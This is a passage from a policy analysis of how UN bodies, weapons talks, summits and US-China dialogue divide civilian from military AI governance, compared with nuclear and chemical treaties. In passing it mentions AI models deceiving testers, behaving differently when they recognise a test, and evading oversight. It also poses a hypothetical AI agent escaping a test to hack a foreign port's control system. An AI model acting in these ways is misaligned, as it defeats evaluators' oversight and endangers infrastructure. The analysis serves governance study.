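ARTICLE 19's case is stronger on safety. A model that might deceive its testers or act against instructions could do more harm if it has access to weapons or military networks. Supporters of limiting the resolutions to the non-military domain can answer that the disarmament bodies may recommend the same precautions, perhaps in stricter form. That would be a good answer if someone coordinated the civilian and military work, since both need the same tests for deception.

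The missing standard is a practical problem for both UN bodies. Under resolution 79/325, the panel can publish thematic briefs as it sees fit. If it prepared one on the theft of model weights, it could describe how companies store the weights, how thieves might copy them and what a stolen model could do, which are all reasonably civilian topics. But it would also have to consider likely thieves, some of whom work for armed forces, and other places where copies exist, such as a defence ministry that has licensed the model.

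The panel could avoid most of the difficulty by writing about the technology rather than its users. It could advise "any organisation that holds the weights" to protect them in certain ways, and a defence ministry could follow the advice without being named in it. Scientists can often work this way, as the panel did in its treatment of loss of control.

Governments that want a common rule have to specify whom it covers. In the 2027 consultations, they might try to agree that every holder of a frontier model should protect it to the same standard and let outsiders check. Someone would soon ask whether this included defence ministries. If it did, any government could object that the subject was outside the non-military mandate, and if it did not, the agreement would protect a company's copy of the weights but let a ministry decide how to protect its own.

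## Separate international talks on military AI

Governments discuss military AI in an expert group on autonomous weapons, in the General Assembly's disarmament committee and at a series of voluntary summits. Supporters of the civilian limits point to these talks when critics complain that nobody is dealing with defence. So far the talks have concentrated on weapons, the choice of targets and the law of war. One General Assembly resolution is broad enough to cover a defence ministry that trains its own general-purpose model, but the only UN meeting it has led to lasted three days, and the United States did not attend.

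### The expert group on lethal autonomous weapons

States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects, such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties, which include the United States, Russia, China and Israel, decide by consensus. They set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems in 2016, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*.

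Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI at all. The group's subject is therefore defined by what a weapon does, whatever technology it uses. It could include a fairly simple gun that fires at whatever its radar detects. It would probably exclude a frontier model that recommends hundreds of targets to an officer, who approves each strike, and a model that writes malicious software for a cyber command.

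In November 2023, the parties agreed the group's mandate for 2024 to 2026. As CCW (2025) records, the group was to work out by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be. It had to do this in the context of the convention's purpose, which ties it to conventional weapons. According to the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the group was supposed to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. It adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the result as a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, agreed by nearly 130 countries.

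### What the November 2026 Review Conference decided

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed that the conference launch negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Because the conference decides by consensus, any one of the three could have blocked the proposal.

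The conference instead gave the expert group two more years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group will now develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, possibly a binding protocol. The old mandate called only for elements of an instrument. But the conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations refused to have the word "negotiate" in the text. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties settled on "develop". The choice of verb could matter in 2028, because a state that dislikes the draft will be able to say that it never agreed to negotiate one. Oil producers made a similar objection in the plastics talks, where the mandate was less carefully worded.

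The new mandate still covers only lethal autonomous weapons. An instrument on them might reduce frontier risk a little. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably. Such a ban could stop an army from letting an unreliable general-purpose model fire weapons by itself, but it would not affect how the army guarded the model's weights or whether the model could help somebody make a pathogen.

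### Resolution 79/239 and the "military domain"

The General Assembly's First Committee deals with disarmament and international security. All UN members sit on it, and it can approve a text by majority vote, so no single state can block its work. In autumn 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea introduced a draft resolution on AI in the military domain. The Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Russia and North Korea voted against it. The Assembly adopted the text as resolution 79/239 on 24 December.

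Under its preamble, resolution 79/239 covers "the whole life cycle" of AI "capabilities applied in the military domain". The listed stages begin with "pre-design" and include development, evaluation, testing, sale and procurement. The resolution "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain", while the UN's civilian panel and Dialogue exclude the military domain. The Assembly has not defined the boundary between the two domains in either case.

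Several passages are relevant to frontier risk. The Assembly wants military AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", the phrase it had used for civilian AI nine months earlier. Its list of dangers includes an arms race, miscalculation and "proliferation to non-State actors", which could plausibly cover the theft of a military model's weights. The resolution refers to human control over the use of force but does not mention loss of control over a model.

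The numbered paragraphs only encourage governments to assess the implications of military AI and to hold exchanges about it. The most concrete task went to the Secretary-General, who had to collect views from governments, companies and others, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", and report back within a year. The sponsors evidently wanted to avoid competing with the CCW group.

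### The informal exchanges in Geneva

The UN Secretary-General released a report on AI in the military domain in mid-2025. It was the first by any Secretary-General on the subject, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. The report's annex also contains submissions from the ICRC and several research groups.

On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted a follow-up, resolution 80/58. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 167 votes in favour and 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, while China voted in favour. The United States had neither opposed nor abstained in the Committee's vote a year earlier. Just Security reports that it now argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN was a gross violation of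 national sovereignty.

At the same meeting, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. That vote was much more divided, at 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions. France, the United Kingdom, Russia and the United States voted against it, although the American and Chinese presidents had affirmed a similar principle when they met in November 2024.

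Under resolution 80/58, states were to hold one three-day meeting to discuss the Secretary-General's report and possible next steps. UNODA's published terms opened it to all states and to companies, researchers and civil society. It took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. The United States did not attend, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) observed that Israel and most of the large technology companies that supply armed forces did not take an active part.

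Over 13 sessions, participants discussed every stage of the technology's life cycle, then nuclear weapons, cyber operations, chemical and biological weapons, and the danger of unintended escalation. They also discussed what "AI in the military domain" means but did not settle it. Much of the debate concerned systems already in use, such as the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces identify targets in Iran earlier in the year.

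Participants spent only one hour on proposals for new rules. Klare lists proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information, and notes that Russia firmly opposed anything binding. The participants agreed that they should meet again, but on little else.

The Geneva talks covered armed forces, unlike the UN's scientific panel. Delegates there could have raised most of the dangers that the panel described a few weeks later, but the setting made a detailed discussion unlikely. Joris and colleagues report that most of the invited speakers were specialists in the law of war, and that companies, which train most of the models in question, were a marginal topic in the official debate. These specialists can explain whether a strike was proportionate, but they may not know whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

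According to Just Security, China used the meeting to accuse the absent United States of weak oversight of its AI companies. That is a civilian subject on most readings of resolution 79/239, which suggests that delegates were not enforcing the limit to military topics very strictly.

### The First Committee in autumn 2026

Most states that spoke in Geneva wanted a permanent UN process on military AI, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. The First Committee meets in October, so it had to decide on such a process before the CCW conference in November settled the future of the autonomous weapons group.

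In October 2026 the Committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons, with 163 states in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The ICRC read the text as a call to negotiate an instrument. The debate seems to have produced less on military AI in general. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* mentions no decision to create a working group, and reports that supporters of regulation were looking ahead to a summit in Nairobi the following April.

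According to the same article, the United States said the UN is not the right place to debate "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, in the military domain. The mandate in Resolution 79/239 would allow this debate. Earlier in the year, the United States had opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies at the UN Disarmament Commission, which works by consensus, so the Commission could meet only informally. A government can therefore keep a subject out of a forum whose mandate clearly covers it, at least where the forum needs that government's consent.

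The UN General Assembly's civilian work on AI still excluded military uses that autumn. In November its Second Committee, which handles economic questions, voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian-sponsored AI resolution that expressly excludes military uses, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) announced a forum for governments, companies and researchers. ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) quotes UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, who said that AI was entering areas such as early warning and reconnaissance, and that it was "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control". The article also reports that all five major nuclear powers, including the United States, helped fund the centre that runs the forum. dpa-AFX's *AI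 On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare* lists the forum's three subjects as responsible conduct by industry, a shared vocabulary, and misuse of AI by armed groups.

UNIDIR's work on industry comes closest to addressing frontier risk, because it concerns decisions that companies make during design and development. But it will produce voluntary guidelines for companies, which would not cover a ministry that trains a model with its own staff. UNIDIR is also a research institute, so governments would have to negotiate any commitments elsewhere.

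### The summits and the Political Declaration

The Netherlands started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) to move the discussion beyond autonomous weapons and to bring in companies and researchers. The first three took place in The Hague in February 2023, in Seoul in September 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, according to GCSP's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026). Kenya will host the fourth in Nairobi in April 2027.

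Support for the summits has fallen since the first two, whose outcomes were each endorsed by about 60 states. China accepted the text from The Hague but not the one from Seoul. At A Coruña, only 35 of 80 states signed the recommendations (Ermert 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*), although these called for little more than a closer assessment of the risks. The Dutch government did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia calls the process "destructive". According to Just Security, the United States is less supportive than before but has not rejected the summits as it has rejected a UN role.

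The host of such a summit can put frontier models on the programme. The companies that build them can attend, and the organisers need no mandate from a parent body. But attendance is voluntary, and a government that signs takes on no legal duty.

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the summit in The Hague. The Declaration covers much more than weapons. It includes payroll and accounting software, so it would cover the army payroll system in this subject's first example. States that endorse it agree that they should test military AI throughout its life and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Those two measures are close to what a rule on loss of control would need, and they apply directly to armed forces. More than 50 states endorsed the Declaration, but China and Russia did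 not. Just Security reports that the United States has since suspended its work on it.

### A defence ministry that trains its own model

Suppose a defence ministry hires engineers, buys chips and trains a general-purpose model about as capable as the best commercial ones. It plans to use the model for logistics, intelligence analysis and cyber operations, but has not yet connected it to any other system. Other governments want to ask how the ministry tests the model and who could steal it.

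| Forum | May it discuss the training? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | No | Their activities are "limited to the non-military domain" |
| Council of Europe convention | No | Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" |
| CCW expert group | No | The mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons |
| General Assembly's First Committee | Yes | Resolution 79/239 covers military AI from "pre-design" onwards |
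| REAIM summits | Yes, if the host agrees | Voluntary, with no fixed mandate |
| UNIDIR's forum | Probably | Can discuss and research, but not negotiate |

Resolution 79/239 concerns capabilities "applied in the military domain", but the stages it lists include development and testing, which come before any application. A ministry developing a model therefore has a weak case for claiming that the resolution doesn't cover the model because it hasn't been applied to anything. A company that trains a model for the general market and licenses it to a ministry a year later has a much stronger case. The resolution covers the procurement and the ministry's use, but the original training looks like civilian AI, which the resolution excludes.

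On paper, the civilian and military talks together cover nearly all of AI. The UN's civilian bodies can discuss a company's training run, and the First Committee can discuss a defence ministry's. Resolution 79/239 encourages "complementarity" between different efforts, so a government that wants both sets of talks to adopt matching recommendations on testing can cite it.

In practice, the separate civilian and military talks leave large gaps. The civilian side has a standing scientific panel, while the three days of talks that resolution 80/58 provided for military AI are over. Neither side defines the boundary between civilian and military AI, so a government can tell the civilian forum that its model is military and the military forum that it is civilian. None of these forums currently has a mandate to draft a single rule for a company and a ministry that hold copies of the same model.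 The General Assembly could give one of them that mandate by an ordinary resolution, since it was the Assembly that limited the scope of both sides.

### Whether specialised forums are better placed

Joris and colleagues, who work for ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, reject the separation. They argue that military AI often builds on general-purpose models from companies that sell to both military and civilian customers, and that talks on it should start from the rules states have already accepted for AI generally. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR made the same suggestion in Geneva. Those rules are a sensible source of ideas, since a good test for deception works equally well on a defence ministry's model. The proposal is harder to defend as a legal argument, because the existing rules that Joris and colleagues cite include the Council of Europe convention and the EU AI Act, which both exclude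 defence, and resolution 78/265, whose definition of AI systems covers only the non-military domain.

The main argument for specialised forums concerns who takes part. When the CCW failed to agree on a negotiating mandate in 2021, diplomats warned that a ban would be of little use without the countries developing the weapons (Anews, *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots*, 2021). Participation matters even more for frontier models, because very few countries can train one. Military powers stay in the CCW largely because its consensus rule lets them block anything that threatens their interests. A specialised forum also attracts officers and defence officials, who have practical knowledge of military systems and little reason to attend a meeting on civilian AI.

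The record supports only part of this. Russia and the United States stayed in the CCW, and the expert group reached consensus on its report with both taking part. But after more than a decade of discussion, the parties have still not agreed to negotiate. The United States also stayed away from the June exchanges, despite the specialised setting and the chance to speak without any risk of being bound. The expertise in these talks is also not quite the right kind, because people who know how to measure a frontier model's dangerous abilities work mostly for its developer or for a government testing institute, and they have no particular obligation to take part in a forum on the law of war.

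Just Security suggests that the sponsors of a new UN working group could offer the United States and Russia a consensus rule, which might make them more willing to take part. Several states want such a group to focus on narrow topics, such as responsible system design. Testing and protecting general-purpose models would fit under that topic, but the consensus rule would let either country insist on excluding them from the group's mandate.

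## Frontier AI summits and the US–China talks

Governments have also discussed the most capable AI models at four international summits, and the United States and China have discussed them with each other. Like the summits on military AI, these talks rest on political agreement and need no mandate from a parent body, so the participants could discuss military AI without a rule change. The summits mostly left it out, but American and Chinese leaders have twice agreed that humans should stay in charge of certain military decisions.

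### Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and Delhi

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its published scope focused on two dangers of frontier AI, misuse and loss of control. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration neither mentions nor excludes military use. It assigns a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to "actors developing frontier AI capabilities". Read literally, this includes a defence ministry that trains its own frontier model, though the governments probably had companies in mind.

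At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers described the dangers more precisely. They warned of models that could help "non-state actors" make or use chemical and biological weapons, wording that leaves out state weapons programmes. They also warned of models that evade human oversight, a danger that doesn't depend on who owns the model. China did not join the ministers' statement.

Sixteen companies made separate commitments in Seoul. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep its risk below them. The promise has no exception for models built for military customers, but it is voluntary, and no government made it.

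France widened the agenda for the Paris summit in February 2025 to cover public interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. According to Tanner and colleagues, France's practice of seating company executives beside heads of government began at this summit. The main statement lists humanitarian law (the law of war) among many subjects for reflection but contains no commitment on military AI. France addressed military AI in a separate declaration on human control over weapons that use AI.

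The United States and Britain refused to sign the main Paris statement. Britain complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. This is evidence against the usual argument that leaving security out makes agreement easier, but it is weak evidence, since Britain was objecting to the statement's silence about the threats AI poses to national security and was not asking for limits on its own forces.

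India organised the Delhi summit in February 2026 around seven themes, including skills, inclusion, science, access to computing power, and safe and trusted AI. None of them was defence, and the final declaration set no rules for armed forces.

The four summit hosts left military use largely unmentioned, although a parallel text in Paris addressed it. Leaving it out is less restrictive than the UN's explicit limit to the "non-military domain", because a later host could add defence ministries to the programme without a vote. But it also gives other governments no basis for asking about a military model. Separate summits on responsible military AI already existed, which gave the hosts an easy reason not to raise the subject.

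### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China matter more to frontier risk than any other pair of countries. The United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China holds about 15%, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel that Tanner and colleagues cite.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. In separate accounts of the meeting, American officials said they had raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on China's technology sector. The two sides did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

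Presidents Biden and Xi went further than their officials had when they met in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for prudence in developing military AI generally, but neither statement defined its terms or provided any way to check compliance.

The Lima statement is good evidence that rivals can agree on a military use of AI. Secrecy was not an obstacle, because neither government had to reveal anything about its models or command systems. The two leaders wanted to make a statement about nuclear weapons and did not need a specialised forum to do so.

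However, the promise required little change from either country. American policy already required a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, and China presumably had no wish to let software start a nuclear war. The promise also covers only the final decision. A model could still interpret the radar data, estimate how long the president has to decide and recommend a launch, and a president who accepted the recommendation within minutes would formally have kept control.

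The statement does not cover the building of advanced models, and it supports few conclusions about that subject. Letting software launch its nuclear weapons would endanger a government, so each side has a reason to keep the promise even if the other cheats. But a government that stopped training larger models while its rival continued could fall behind commercially and militarily, so it would want to know what was happening in the rival's data centres, including military ones. The two sides would have to agree on what to measure and who could inspect. They settled neither question in Lima, and the promise about nuclear weapons did not require them to.

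### What the 2026 dialogue covers

President Donald Trump and Xi agreed on a new round of AI talks in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials believe such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing can expect to learn the same about the United States, but both governments also have a reason to say little about their most sensitive systems.

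The first exchange took place that September. China's commerce ministry placed it under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) names US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng as the chairs.

Trump and Xi then announced a standing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents at their Washington summit in late September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical texts. Both describe the dialogue as a way to exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of AI, which the White House text calls "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Neither passage mentions or excludes military AI, and "risks" is broad enough to include it.

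Bessent was more specific in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted to prevent a misunderstanding between "our two systems". Testing is closely related to frontier risk, but advice about what to do before release is of limited use for a model that a defence ministry trains and never releases. Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary for the Chinese news group Caixin, proposes that the next step be to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That discussion would have the same limit.

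The trade setting may narrow the dialogue more than its wording does, because finance and commerce officials run it. This is less of a handicap on the American side because Bessent's department, the Treasury, has a role in handling the models that the talks are about, though mainly commercial ones. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of June 2026 under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before release. The order gives the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency.

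The two armed forces also have their own channels. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2–3 November, a week before Bessent's speech. Its published aim was to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, nearly the same aim Bessent had for the AI dialogue. The Chinese defence ministry's summary does not mention AI.

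It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. United Daily News reported that the two sides had scheduled it for 27 November and were preparing it under the trade consultations. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November does not seem to have replaced it, since on 24 November Caixin still described the exchange as due that month. Neither government appears to have published a result.

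### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen, at least according to the American side. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that both agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This would extend the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to a much wider range of military action.

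The evidence for this agreement is weaker than for the Lima statement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. In the Chinese account, summarised in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That wording could cover military AI, but it could equally refer to a chatbot company losing control of its model. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article, notes that China's foreign ministry named no specific limits on military systems.

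| Meeting | What the governments agreed | Military use | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing jointly | No joint text | Separate accounts |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Included | Written |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Not mentioned | Written, in parallel texts |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans are involved in major military operations | Included, according to Bessent | Spoken account by one side |

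Even if Xi accepted Bessent's wording, it leaves much open. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. If one approval were enough, an officer could start an air campaign and leave software to choose hundreds of targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments have not explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance.

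Some of the content could come from domestic rules. Tanner and colleagues report that in June Trump ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. If each country published a rule about who must approve what, the other could at least compare the text with the promise. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The Lima sentence has the same weakness, but the problem would arise far more often in conventional operations, because armies launch them regularly.

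Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Still, the announcement was a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add guardrails. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to talk. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. These views are consistent, because a leader who talks because he is ahead has little reason to accept a limit that would let the other side catch up.

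### An incident with an unknown owner

The incident channel could help even without any agreement on limits. OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited by The Straits Times, writes that it is unclear how one government would assure the other that a similar breach of sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure was not a deliberate attack.

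Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and breaks into a Chinese port's control system. If the company tells its government quickly, an American official can use the channel to explain what happened and perhaps help stop the agent. The explanation benefits both sides and need not reveal any military secrets.

The same call is much harder to make if the agent belongs to an American military cyber unit. The published texts do not exclude military incidents, so the official could in principle use the channel. But the official would have to admit that the unit was running such an agent, and China might reasonably doubt that the break-in was an accident. In the company's case, China might also doubt a truthful explanation, because a government that had ordered an attack would have good reason to blame a company's test.

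Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder whom The Straits Times also cites, wants to know how the governments define an "incident" and who staffs each end of the channel. In the port case, the staffing could determine whether the channel works. Trade officials may have no authority to discuss a cyber unit, and the officers in the military crisis group may know nothing about the company's test. For the channel to work before anyone knows who owns the agent, each government needs people on it who can question both its companies and its armed forces.

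## How older treaties dealt with technology used by both civilians and armed forces

A company and an army could use the same AI agent to break into a port's computers, and governments faced this kind of problem long before AI. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station, a submarine or a bomb, chlorine can clean drinking water or kill people, and air forces burn much the same fuel as airlines. Nuclear safeguards let a state withdraw material from inspection for some military uses, while the Chemical Weapons Convention applies to armed forces in full. The climate agreements exclude a small group of military emissions from national totals and let governments disclose little about the rest.

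### Paragraph 14 of the model safeguards agreement

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they keep this promise through *safeguards*, a system of accounting and inspection for nuclear material.

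Safeguards apply to material in "peaceful nuclear activities". As Mayhew (2023), in *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*, explains, the NPT prohibits nuclear explosives but no other military use, however highly a state enriches its uranium. A submarine reactor is military but is not an explosive, so neither the ban nor the duty to accept inspection clearly covers its fuel. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for safeguards agreements, deals with this case. A state that wants to put safeguarded uranium into a submarine has to follow these steps:

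1. The state informs the Agency of the activity. It must make clear that the use breaks no earlier promise to keep the material in peaceful use, and that the material will not go into nuclear weapons while safeguards are suspended.
2. The state and the Agency make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
3. The state keeps the Agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material, and of any exports.
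4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity, for instance if the navy hands over spent fuel for civilian storage.

The Agency must agree to each arrangement, but its agreement covers only matters such as timing, procedures and reporting. Under paragraph 14(c), it must not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The provision is therefore a permissive exemption that is partly self-judging, because the state alone decides whether it wants a nuclear submarine but cannot end safeguards on the fuel just by announcing one.

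According to Mayhew, the IAEA's Director General proposed a stricter version, in which the agency's 35-member Board of Governors would have to approve every arrangement. The committee that negotiated the model agreement rejected this on the grounds that the NPT permitted such uses and no government should be able to block one it disliked. The Director General may consult the Board but does not have to.

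Paragraph 14 does not apply to the five nuclear-weapon states, because the NPT obliges only the other parties to accept safeguards. The preamble to Britain's agreement with the Agency (UK government, 2018) describes this duty the same way. Britain accepts safeguards voluntarily and can exclude material for reasons of national security. The countries with the largest military nuclear programmes therefore keep those programmes outside inspection.

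### The Australian, Brazilian and South Korean submarines

No country used paragraph 14 for half a century. The Federation of American Scientists' *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017) covers the case of Canada, which considered nuclear-powered submarines in the 1980s but gave up the plan. Three countries are now negotiating arrangements with the IAEA. None had concluded one by November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*.

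Australia plans to acquire eight submarines under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States. The reactors will use weapon-grade uranium, delivered in welded units that need no refuelling during the submarine's life. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium, reprocess fuel or open the reactors. Its two partners may transfer nuclear material only after Australia has an arrangement with the IAEA, according to the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna.

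The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, reported in *Agenda item 11* (2026) that the IAEA had already visited relevant locations and taken environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work. Australia and the IAEA are still discussing how to account for material at the new facilities. The three partners say the IAEA will be able to confirm at every stage of the submarines' life that nobody has diverted any material.

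Brazil is building its submarine and making the fuel itself, and will use low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for a bomb without further enrichment. Its safeguards agreement, shared with Argentina, has a different clause, Article 13, which names submarines and prototypes and provides for "special procedures" during their use. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) describes how the Agency, Brazil and a joint Brazilian-Argentine inspectorate developed a way to check the design of a land-based reactor without exposing sensitive information. They tried it at the site in September 2024. They have time to refine it, because the submarine is now due in 2038, 13 years late, according to *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026).

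South Korea asked for talks in September 2026 and held its first technical consultation with the IAEA on 8 October. It wants to make its fuel at home from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20%. A South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington would not supply nuclear material if the consultations went badly. A supplier can therefore impose a condition that the safeguards agreement does not contain, but it has no such leverage over a country that enriches its own uranium, as Brazil does.

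China and the AUKUS partners disagree about who should decide how the IAEA monitors submarine fuel. At the IAEA Board's November 2026 meeting, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*, China's ambassador said that the Board and all member states should settle the arrangements for South Korea. The United States replied that the IAEA already has authority to negotiate them. Britain had defended the same position for Australia two months earlier in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), arguing that states have a right to deal with the IAEA in confidence and denying that anyone would bypass the Board.

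The Director General has promised to send each finished arrangement to the Board "for appropriate action", which could mean a vote to approve it or only a discussion. The drafting history supports the American and British view, since the negotiators deliberately left out Board approval. But China has a reasonable point about the stakes, because the first arrangement will set a precedent for every other non-nuclear-weapon state, including some that the AUKUS partners trust much less than they trust Australia.

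In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation to the IAEA's Comprehensive Safeguards*, Rauf (2026) calls paragraph 14 a loophole. He expects the three programmes to put several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium outside safeguards. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium as enough for one bomb. Rauf also asks whether a later Australian government could reverse the promise not to open the reactors.

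The sealed units make diversion difficult, because a navy would have to disable an expensive submarine and cut open its reactor. A more serious problem is that inspectors might not learn of a diversion for decades if they could examine the fuel only when a submarine retired. Safeguards are meant to detect diversion early, so the arrangements will need some way to check that the fuel is still in the reactor while the submarine is in service. Paragraph 14 does not require such checks, so they depend on what each state will accept.

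### The general purpose criterion

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, counts all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them as chemical weapons, unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the *general purpose criterion*.

The permitted purposes fall into four groups:

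- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work
- protection against toxic chemicals, such as testing gas masks
- military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an army may store poisonous rocket fuel because it uses the fuel for its energy, not its toxicity. It may also keep chlorine to purify drinking water, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if soldiers put it in a bomb to poison people. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the convention has no general exemption for military purposes.

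The Chemical Weapons Convention's wording on types and quantities makes a false claim about a chemical's purpose easier to expose. A government could say that a stock of nerve agent was for testing protective suits, but such tests need very little. The convention limits each state to one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes combined.

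The criterion does not depend on a list, so it also covers substances the drafters had never heard of. The convention's lists, called schedules, mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors must routinely check. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent of the Novichok group against a former Russian spy. The parties added these agents to the schedules only the following year, but using one as a poison was already illegal.

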